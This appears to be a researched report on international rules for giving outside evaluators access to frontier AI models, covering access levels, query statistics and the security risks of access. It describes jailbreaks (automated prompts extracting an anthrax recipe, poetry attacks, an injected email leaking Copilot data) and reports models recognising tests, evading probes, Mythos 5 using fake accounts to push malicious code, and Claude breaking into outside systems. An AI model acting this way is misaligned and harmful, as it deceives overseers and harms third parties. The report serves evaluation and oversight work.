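# International rules for evaluator access to frontier AI models, and how cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers could coordinate

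## Who tests frontier models, and why access became an international question

Evaluator access is the use of a model, the information about it, and the time that a person or organization outside an AI company receives to test it. The question of access arises mainly for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Such models can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. Outside testers try to find out how much a particular model could help with such harm and how well its safeguards hold. Their agreement with the company mostly determines what they may see and for how long.

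### Models, weights and evaluations

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A model's weights are numbers that represent the strength of its internal connections, and training adjusts them repeatedly. Once training ends, the weights are more or less the model. Developers guard them closely because anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and train the safeguards out of it. ChatGPT is a system, which combines a model with a chat window, filters and standing instructions. A harmful request that fails on the ChatGPT website may therefore succeed with the bare model.

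An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists four common types. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could enable severe harm, such as an automated cyberattack. Propensity assessments look for unwanted behaviour such as deception or sabotage. Safeguard tests are attempts to get round a model's protections. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people attempting a harmful task.

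Two exercises at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show the difference between testing safeguards and testing capabilities. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four testers there who asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, but it eventually gave them a recipe after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. To test capabilities, AISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack takes a skilled human about 20 hours, and AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

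Whether an outsider can run such tests depends first on how the developer distributes the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders can only send text in and get text out. They can do some testing this way without special permission, but only on the version on sale, with its filters on and under the developer's terms of use. Evaluators can test a model before release, work on a version without safeguards, or see the weights, training data or internal results only if the developer consents or a law compels it. Outsiders also cannot build an equivalent model to study instead. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and they note that companies hold internal systems more capable than any they sell.

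Even an evaluation with extensive access does not prove a model safe. Models can increasingly tell tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, and test results before release often fail to predict behaviour afterwards. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, also tend to miss flaws when they have little access or few resources. An evaluator who finds nothing through the public product may have lacked the access needed to find a flaw. Researchers therefore grade access in levels, from only using the model to fully inspecting its internals.

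### The evaluators

Developers test their own models first and know them better than anyone else. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, gives the industry's view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says that outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test its safety claims by other methods, or provide expertise it lacks, but that this work complements internal testing rather than replacing it. Companies have an obvious interest in saying that outside testing cannot replace their own. The case for outside testing is compatible with that position, since it requires only that some outsiders can do things a company's own staff cannot.

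Governments have the clearest case for access to frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department and reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. According to Hurel and colleagues, it tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the New York Times reported that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it examined. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

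The main thing a state can add to testing is classified knowledge. Intelligence services know things about the methods of hostile governments that a company's biologists and security engineers do not. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the two institutes with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. A company may praise its government partners out of politeness, but Anthropic also reports that it restructured part of its safeguards after the government testers found a way round them, which is stronger evidence of their value. State testing also has a political advantage, since Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, told the New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework".

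Both institutes work within limits. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. It is unclear how much AISI learns about how models are made. The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information on how top models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. CAISI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after a presidential order of 29 September replaced "artificial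 intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains. Its agreements with developers still use the name CAISI.

Private and non-profit evaluators tend to specialise. METR, a non-profit, measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and the company Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. These groups bring their own methods and can run the same test on unreleased models from rival companies, which no developer can do. They can also repeat a developer's own tests, which the Frontier Model Forum notes often exposes errors in how the company ran a test, or scores that change when someone slightly rewords the prompt. The Forum also acknowledges that few organisations can yet do this work rigorously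 and securely.

Independent researchers, mostly academics and freelance security specialists, usually have the least access, but they are numerous and try a wide variety of approaches. Academics in Italy used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model, which a company's own team could easily have overlooked. In Anthropic's experience, public bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler attacks that take deep technical knowledge.

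### Two professions

The people who do this work come largely from cybersecurity and AI safety research. Cybersecurity experts protect systems against adversaries, often through penetration testing, in which someone with permission attacks a network to find its weak points before a criminal does. AI safety researchers study what models can do and whether they behave as intended, a property they call alignment. The problems they study don't always involve an attacker, since a model may mislead its user, or perform below its real ability in a test, without anyone tampering with it. The terms "safe" and "secure" reflect this split between the fields. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it withstands technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak.

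Testing whether a model can break into a company's network requires both cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. A security specialist can judge whether the exercise resembles a real intrusion or merely rewards puzzle-solving. The Frontier Model Forum raises this doubt about the "capture the flag" contests common in the field. A safety researcher knows how to draw out the model's full abilities and notice when it is performing below them. Security experience also helps in managing access, because each outside tester's account is another way into the developer's systems. Hurel and colleagues observe that cybersecurity professionals have been managing stolen credentials and forgotten accounts for decades. The two fields also meet at AISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025, when, according to the OECD, its remit broadened to include AI-enabled cyber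 threats.

### Testing, defending and enforcing

Discussions of "access to frontier models" often conflate purposes that call for different rules. Evaluators receive a model to test it and report what they find, while defenders receive it to use it, for instance to find and fix holes in a bank's software. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, serves defenders: the company vets cybersecurity researchers and lets those who pass use more permissive versions of its models. Hurel and colleagues treat the programme as separate from evaluator access because it covers only cybersecurity. A company could give a model with strong hacking abilities to many vetted defenders without any of them checking whether it deceives its users or helps with biological weapons.

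A regulator seeks access to enforce the law. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to carry out dangerous-capability evaluations and adversarial testing. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules. AISI and CAISI are government bodies but not regulators in this sense, because they test by agreement and cannot penalise a company that declines. Regulation can also give outside evaluators access. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 document that helps developers show compliance with the Act, commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources".

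### From Bletchley to 2026

Most countries have no frontier AI developer. Of the notable AI models that appeared in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. People use these models outside the countries where they are built, so harm may occur where the government has no authority over the developer. Many governments also lack the means to test the models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, compared the preparedness of 24 countries using public information. Most did fairly well on institutions and organisation but were weaker on technical safety, evaluation and verification. The report calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable, but Bengio and colleagues list drawbacks of coordination,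 including loss of national sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiment and long negotiations.

The current arrangements developed quickly. In November 2023 Sunak announced the British institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him how fast the technology was moving. The United States set up its own institute, which began testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that these were still running two years later under updated terms. Ten other countries founded similar bodies, and in November 2024 an international network of them, now called NAAIMES, held its first meeting. In 2025 the emphasis shifted from safety towards security. Britain renamed its institute, and the Trump administration turned the American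 one into CAISI, with a focus on national security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear of its hacking abilities. Britain's AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it had still not been released. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The restriction lasted 17 days.

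RUSI had reported in May that there was no shared international standard or framework for giving third parties access to frontier AI models. Hurel and colleagues found that developers decided on access ad hoc, that expectations about security were inconsistent, and that organisations and jurisdictions used different terms for levels of access. They drew on consultations and three workshops, which together involved 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and the cybersecurity field. Google supported the project, which covered only closed models.

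## How much access an evaluation needs

The access an evaluator needs depends on what they want to conclude. An evaluator who gets a chatbot to produce a working recipe for a nerve agent has shown that its safeguards fail, whatever else the developer withheld. It is much harder to show that the chatbot cannot produce such a recipe, because the evaluator may have tried the wrong prompts, run out of time or been blocked by a filter that an attacker could remove. Arguments over access are mostly about these negative conclusions, which developers rely on when they call a model safe enough to release.

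### Model access, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed a common way to describe access, which developers and evaluators had lacked. The proposal separates access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for the work. An evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another.

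Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. It scores every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. A black-box evaluator sees only the resulting text. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities behind each token, or the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. White-box access is full access to the model, including its activations (the numbers the network computes while producing an answer) and gradients (which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output).

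Black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues use the term, can go well beyond what a paying customer gets. It can include a "helpful-only" version of the model that was not trained to refuse, snapshots from different points in training, and the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. The evaluator may also be able to turn off the filters that screen prompts and replies. Without these options, a tester who gets a refusal may not know whether the model lacked the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer.

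Four kinds of information help evaluators: training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. Companies can disclose each in more or less detail. For internal test results, the least they can offer is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods and margins of error, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts. Transcripts let an outsider check whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test.

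### Three access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, training snapshots, raw chains of thought and control over filters | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and full access to the filters |
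| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safety filters | Adds tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, and detailed testing methods | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
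| What it allows | Basic assurance; finding obvious flaws | Targeted tests, better estimates of capability, harder tests of safeguards | Testing the limits of capability; checking the company's reported results |
| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

The levels are also an attempt to clarify the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code names three standards that could count as appropriate but doesn't describe any of them concretely. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to "best practice", meaning what providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. They match AL2 to "the state of the art", the forefront of current research and technology, and AL3 to "more innovative" methods that go beyond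 it.

For AL1, Charnock and colleagues rely partly on existing practice, since leading developers already give some outsiders black-box access before release, and partly on an inference from the Code. Under the Code, evaluators who monitor a model after its release should get the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators should also get these before release, because sharing them then carries similar risks and costs.

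The precedents for AL2 come from different companies at different times. Between 2022 and 2023, companies offered outsiders fine-tuning on custom data, control over some sampling settings, and token probabilities. Later, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes details of their safety filters, including known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues do not point to any single evaluation that had all of this at once, so their "state of the art" is a composite of these precedents. They still consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier developers. AL3 has no such precedent, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

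The match between levels and standards is an interpretation that the European Commission has not endorsed. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement, and that meeting "best practice" may not be enough to comply with it. They also worked only from public information, so companies may privately have given evaluators more than the levels assume. The levels are still a useful vocabulary, even for people who reject the legal reading, because a developer can say that an evaluation had AL1 model access and AL2 information, and others will know roughly what that means.

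### How long evaluators have had

The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had far less. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no access before release to more than 20 business days, but they could not find a company that appeared to have exceeded 20. The time allowed for some evaluations of leading models has therefore fallen short of even AL1.

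With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to use tests they already have. They can try known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and run public benchmarks, but they usually cannot design new tests, build the software that lets a model work through long tasks, or repeat a failed run. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release, through an API (a connection for sending a model queries from software) and with a little extra information from the company. It ran a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to establish that limit. METR concluded, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

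Giving evaluators more time by starting early also has a drawback. A developer may keep changing a model until shortly before release, so evaluators may test something rather different from what customers get. This seems to have happened with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, AISI found a substantial gap in ability between the early version it first reviewed and the final one. A rule that guarantees 20 days should therefore also guarantee a shorter check on the final version.

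### The argument for seeing inside

The case for deeper access comes largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, apply its argument to dangerous capabilities. The argument is that evaluators need to see a model's internals because they will miss some of what it can do if they see only its outputs. A developer that doesn't know about a dangerous capability may then release a model that it should have held back or protected better.

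Casper and colleagues give several reasons why testing outputs alone is not enough. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and their choice of prompts shapes what they find. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box testers also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. Access to the model's internals helps with some of these problems. An attacker can use gradients, rather than guesswork, to find changes to a prompt that will push the model towards a harmful answer. A little fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

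The evidence for these methods comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, nobody outside the companies had tried them on a closed frontier model, so how much they would add there is unknown. In METR's evaluation of Mythos 5, white-box access also would not have supplied the extra hard tasks that METR said it would need to set a limit through capability testing alone.

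It is also unclear whether every flaw that white-box methods uncover matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, because it shows how the system would behave in practice and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. A customer of a closed model cannot alter its activations, so a flaw that appears only when they are altered may never hurt anyone. It could still matter, though, because customers can sometimes fine-tune closed models, thieves might steal the weights, and someone may later find a prompt that has the same effect. Black-box tests are the better guide to what a model does now, while white-box tests better show what it might do in the hands of a more capable attacker. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the white-box result is worth having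 even if it overstates the present danger.

Whether missed capabilities lead to bad release decisions depends on the developer. An outside test improves the decision only if the company learns something new from it, or something it would have preferred to ignore, and then acts on it. Anthropic, for example, changed its safeguards after government testers defeated them. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time and context are also less likely to overstate a model's dangers, which gives developers their own reason to grant more access.

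Even if both premises hold, some evaluators may not need the weights. Casper and colleagues asked for white-box access and also for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues think that richer information can partly make up for a short evaluation, and deeper model access for limited information, but that one can't fully replace another. For example, a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, is very hard to find from outputs even for someone who has read all of the training data.

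Developers' objections are mainly about leaks, cost and delay. An evaluator who sees token probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, and a list of weaknesses in its filters would be valuable to criminals. Casper and colleagues respond by proposing what they call de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. This prevents the worst outcome, the loss of the weights, but evaluators would still learn secrets that could leak.

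Charnock and colleagues are less persuasive about the burden on developers. They observe that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, and suggest that the benefits of expanding access might therefore outweigh the burdens. But most of those assessments were short and shallow, so they are weak evidence that companies would find a month of white-box work worthwhile. Supervising evaluators takes staff who understand both the model and the security rules, and some developers may not have them. Standard terms would reduce the time developers and evaluators spend negotiating. Four weeks is also a long delay for a company racing its competitors, though a rule that applied to all of them would spread the burden more evenly.

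### How many queries are enough

Some of the disagreement about black-box testing is about how likely a given number of queries is to reveal a rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 queries, on average, and that each query is independent. The chance that 3,000 queries all fail to show the behaviour is (1 − 0.0001)^3000, or about 74%, so an evaluator who sent that many would usually miss it. With 30,000 queries, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%.

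To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an evaluator needs a number of queries roughly equal to three divided by the behaviour's frequency. An evaluator who sees no incident in 3,000 queries can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the behaviour is rarer than about one in 1,000. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 requests would still occur about 100 times a day on a service that answers a million similar requests daily.

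Query limits can therefore determine whether an evaluation finds a rare behaviour. If a developer allows 1,000 queries a day, an evaluator has a 61% chance of missing the one-in-10,000 behaviour after five working days, 14% after 20 and 5% after 30. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rate limits on commercial products may prevent statistically significant results. It would be better to decide first how rare a failure the evaluation needs to detect, and then set the allowance to match. For harms that would be serious even once in a million uses, the evaluator would need about three million queries, which is a reason to look for other methods.

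An evaluator with grey-box access to token probabilities can sometimes determine how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. This works best for short answers, because a harmful plan can run to thousands of tokens and take many forms, and the probability of one form doesn't include the others.

Sampling is even harder when tasks are long, because running a model for hours at a time would be expensive to repeat 30,000 times. Ten runs of each of METR's 38 software tasks would total only 380 runs, which would have about a 96% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. METR was measuring what Mythos 5 could do, not looking for rare misconduct.

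Sending more queries also doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. Three thousand rewordings of one prompt don't count as 3,000 independent trials. If a backdoor responds only to a secret phrase, an evaluator could send a billion ordinary prompts without finding it. Testing a model with its filters on may measure the filters more than the model itself.

Someone also has to notice the behaviour when it occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. If each occupied a single transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have missed all three about 94% of the time. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the scan had overlooked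 a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. An outsider would have needed the records to learn of these incidents, because querying the model could not have revealed them.

### What access cannot settle

By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results useful, a question these commitments left open. Access lets an evaluator make observations, but these count as evidence only if the evaluator has reason to think they would have been different if the model were dangerous.

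Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies where the risk is that humans lose control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A model may score well on a test of behaviour only because training taught it to do well on such tests. This is a version of the problem Gasser et al. (2026) describe in *AI's Measurement Trap*, where a metric is optimised instead of the objective it is supposed to track. The objection is weaker for other dangers. If a model completes a realistic network attack in a test, the evaluator has definite evidence of its hacking ability.

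Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, 30,000 clean queries measure how often it misbehaves when suspicious, and it could behave quite differently with real users. Gasser et al. point to direct evidence that frontier models can recognise that they are being evaluated and detect what the evaluation is for. Monitoring a model in use is also getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports from pre-release testing that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. Monitors often read the model's chain of thought. If that text becomes less revealing, AL1 will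 give evaluators less information than it did when Charnock and colleagues drew it up.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and evaluators have found it hard to tell how often models behave well because they know they are being tested. In earlier tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behaviour. The same question came up after Mythos 5, during an AISI evaluation, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, one of the best-resourced evaluators in the world, disagreed about whether the improvement came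 from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need white-box access so that they could look for signs of suspicion in a model's activations, then weaken those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from the access it recommends, but the reasoning is sound. If a model can adjust its outputs to suit the occasion, those outputs can't prove that it behaves well. Internals may not be fully reliable either. Evaluators can use probes, which are tools that read a particular property, such as deception, from a model's activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from December 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to evade, on request, probes they had not encountered before. The result doesn't show that models evade probes without such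 training.

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 relied on very different amounts of information. In August, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". The report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but acknowledged that Anthropic's models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from that document alone and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

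Their October review therefore used some non-public information, but not the records behind the report. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and they expected later work to have different terms. They made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can judge whether a company's argument is coherent, but they cannot check whether it ran its tests well or overlooked some of its transcripts, as Anthropic had done in its first search for break-ins.

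METR gained much deeper access the same month. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could now use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data to assess a different danger, that models might speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the company's February report on the same danger. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic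 also shared non-public material, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The October and November reviews cover different risks, so comparing them cannot show how much the extra access helped.

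## The security risks of letting evaluators in, and how to limit them

When Anthropic let six METR staff use its internal systems, it increased the number of people who could leak information from them. Fear of leaks is the main reason developers refuse this kind of access. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026), McCann-Sayles and Verma, of the secure-computing company Tinfoil, say that developers worry most about the loss of weights or architecture, and that even the size of the weights can be sensitive.

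Hurel and colleagues set out the security risks of outside evaluation in a framework for RUSI. Their three online workshops in late 2025 covered these risks, how they vary with the type of access, and how to reduce them. The framework covers closed models before and after release, but only evaluators that are companies or independent researchers, so it does not say how a developer should share a model with a government institute such as AISI. Google supported the project and would have to follow any rule that grew out of it, but one of the paper's main recommendations is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

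### Seven categories of risk

Most of RUSI's examples come from outside third-party evaluation, and companies disclose few incidents of any kind. Three of its seven categories concern the model and the knowledge behind it:

- **Model theft** means acquiring a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training another model on the first one's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models through large numbers of automated queries.
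- **Capability reconstruction** means learning enough about how a developer trains its models to build a similar one. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the data centres where the company trains AI.
- **Model manipulation** is a lasting change to the model itself, for example through poisoned training data or the removal of safety controls. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, came from an open model that its creator claimed to have fine-tuned on data about malware.

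The other four concern safeguards, accounts and mistakes:

- **A jailbreak or safety bypass** gets round a model's controls but leaves the model unchanged. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data.
- **Credential compromise** means that an attacker obtains an approved user's login. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to a chatbot called Drift and used them to take large volumes of Salesforce customer data.
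- **Access persistence** means that an account still works after permission has ended. RUSI's example is a contractor's folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models, which Business Insider found open to anyone. It fits the category poorly, because the fault was a wrong setting and not an account that outlived its purpose.
- **Accidental exposure** involves no attacker. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, weights included, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

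Hurel and colleagues treat an eighth item, weaponisation, as a possible outcome of the others. Weaponisation means using a model to do real harm. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations.

A month before the paper came out, a case emerged that did involve an evaluator's account. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, to work out where the model was. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the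 contractor's environment. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) notes that the group still had access when Bloomberg broke the story, which suggests that monitoring had missed the intrusion. Anthropic has since revoked the group's access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC.

The framework deals mainly with harm that people cause, deliberately or by mistake, and mostly sets aside misbehaviour by the model itself. That gap matters for cybersecurity testing because, in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude broke into outside systems during tests without any human attacker.

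### The Access–Risk Matrix

The Access–Risk Matrix lists these risks by the type of access an evaluator might receive. The paper's text refers to seven types, but the table has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. Configuration means system prompts and settings, environment means the tools and outside connections a model can use, and infrastructure means the hardware that runs the model.

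A high rating means that the access is a primary means of attack and that the attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and a low rating means that it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks combinations that Hurel and colleagues consider not applicable.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
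|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
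| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The riskiest type of access is write access, the ability to change a model's weights, activations or safety controls. Someone with it could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Every type of access carries some risk, since even ordinary queries allow some distillation. Information that looks harmless, such as an old evaluation report, can also help an attacker who has another way in. Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make all the other risks worse, so Hurel and colleagues consider it essential to manage and revoke access carefully in every evaluation.

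The ratings are expert judgements based on published research, known incidents and the workshop discussions. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to revision, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. The ratings do not estimate how likely a threat is or how much damage it would do, so a developer cannot add up a row and weigh the total against the value of an evaluation.

Parts of the matrix are also hard to reconcile with the text. Hurel and colleagues call queries and evaluation results the least risky types overall, but configuration is the only row with no high rating. They mark persistence as not applicable to reading internals, although an account that could still read the weights after a contract ended would be dangerous.

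### A request to read the weights

Suppose an evaluator asks to read a closed model's weights and activations in order to look for a backdoor. The request belongs in the row for reading internals, where theft and accidental exposure rate high. Hurel and colleagues recommend these controls for the two risks:

| Risk | Technical controls (developer responsible) | Procedural controls (joint responsibility) | Contractual controls (joint responsibility) |
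|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves for access to weights; confidential inference; an environment that allows no export; watermarked outputs | Access limited to the evaluation; session logs and reviews; limits on API access; rules for storing and moving transcripts; staff screening | Intellectual property clauses; a duty to destroy data |
| Accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; tools that prevent data loss; secure handling environments | Security training; a plan for unexpected discoveries; a security standard for outside access | A duty to report incidents; joint security standards |

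The developer would probably start by narrowing the request. A search for a backdoor may need activations and gradients but not a copy of the weights, so the evaluator could work in an environment that lets it run analyses and export only the results. The developer would build this environment and log each session. The evaluator would send screened and trained staff and follow agreed rules for storing its transcripts. Their contract would set out whom to notify after a leak and what the evaluator must delete when the evaluation ends.

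The medium ratings call for further controls. The developer would protect credentials by requiring a hardware security key at login and giving each account as few privileges as possible. The contract could make access conditional on an assessment of the evaluator's own security. The developer would guard against reconstruction by sharing technical details only with people who need them, and the contract would forbid the evaluator from collecting outputs for distillation. The account should also expire automatically, regardless of what the matrix implies about persistence.

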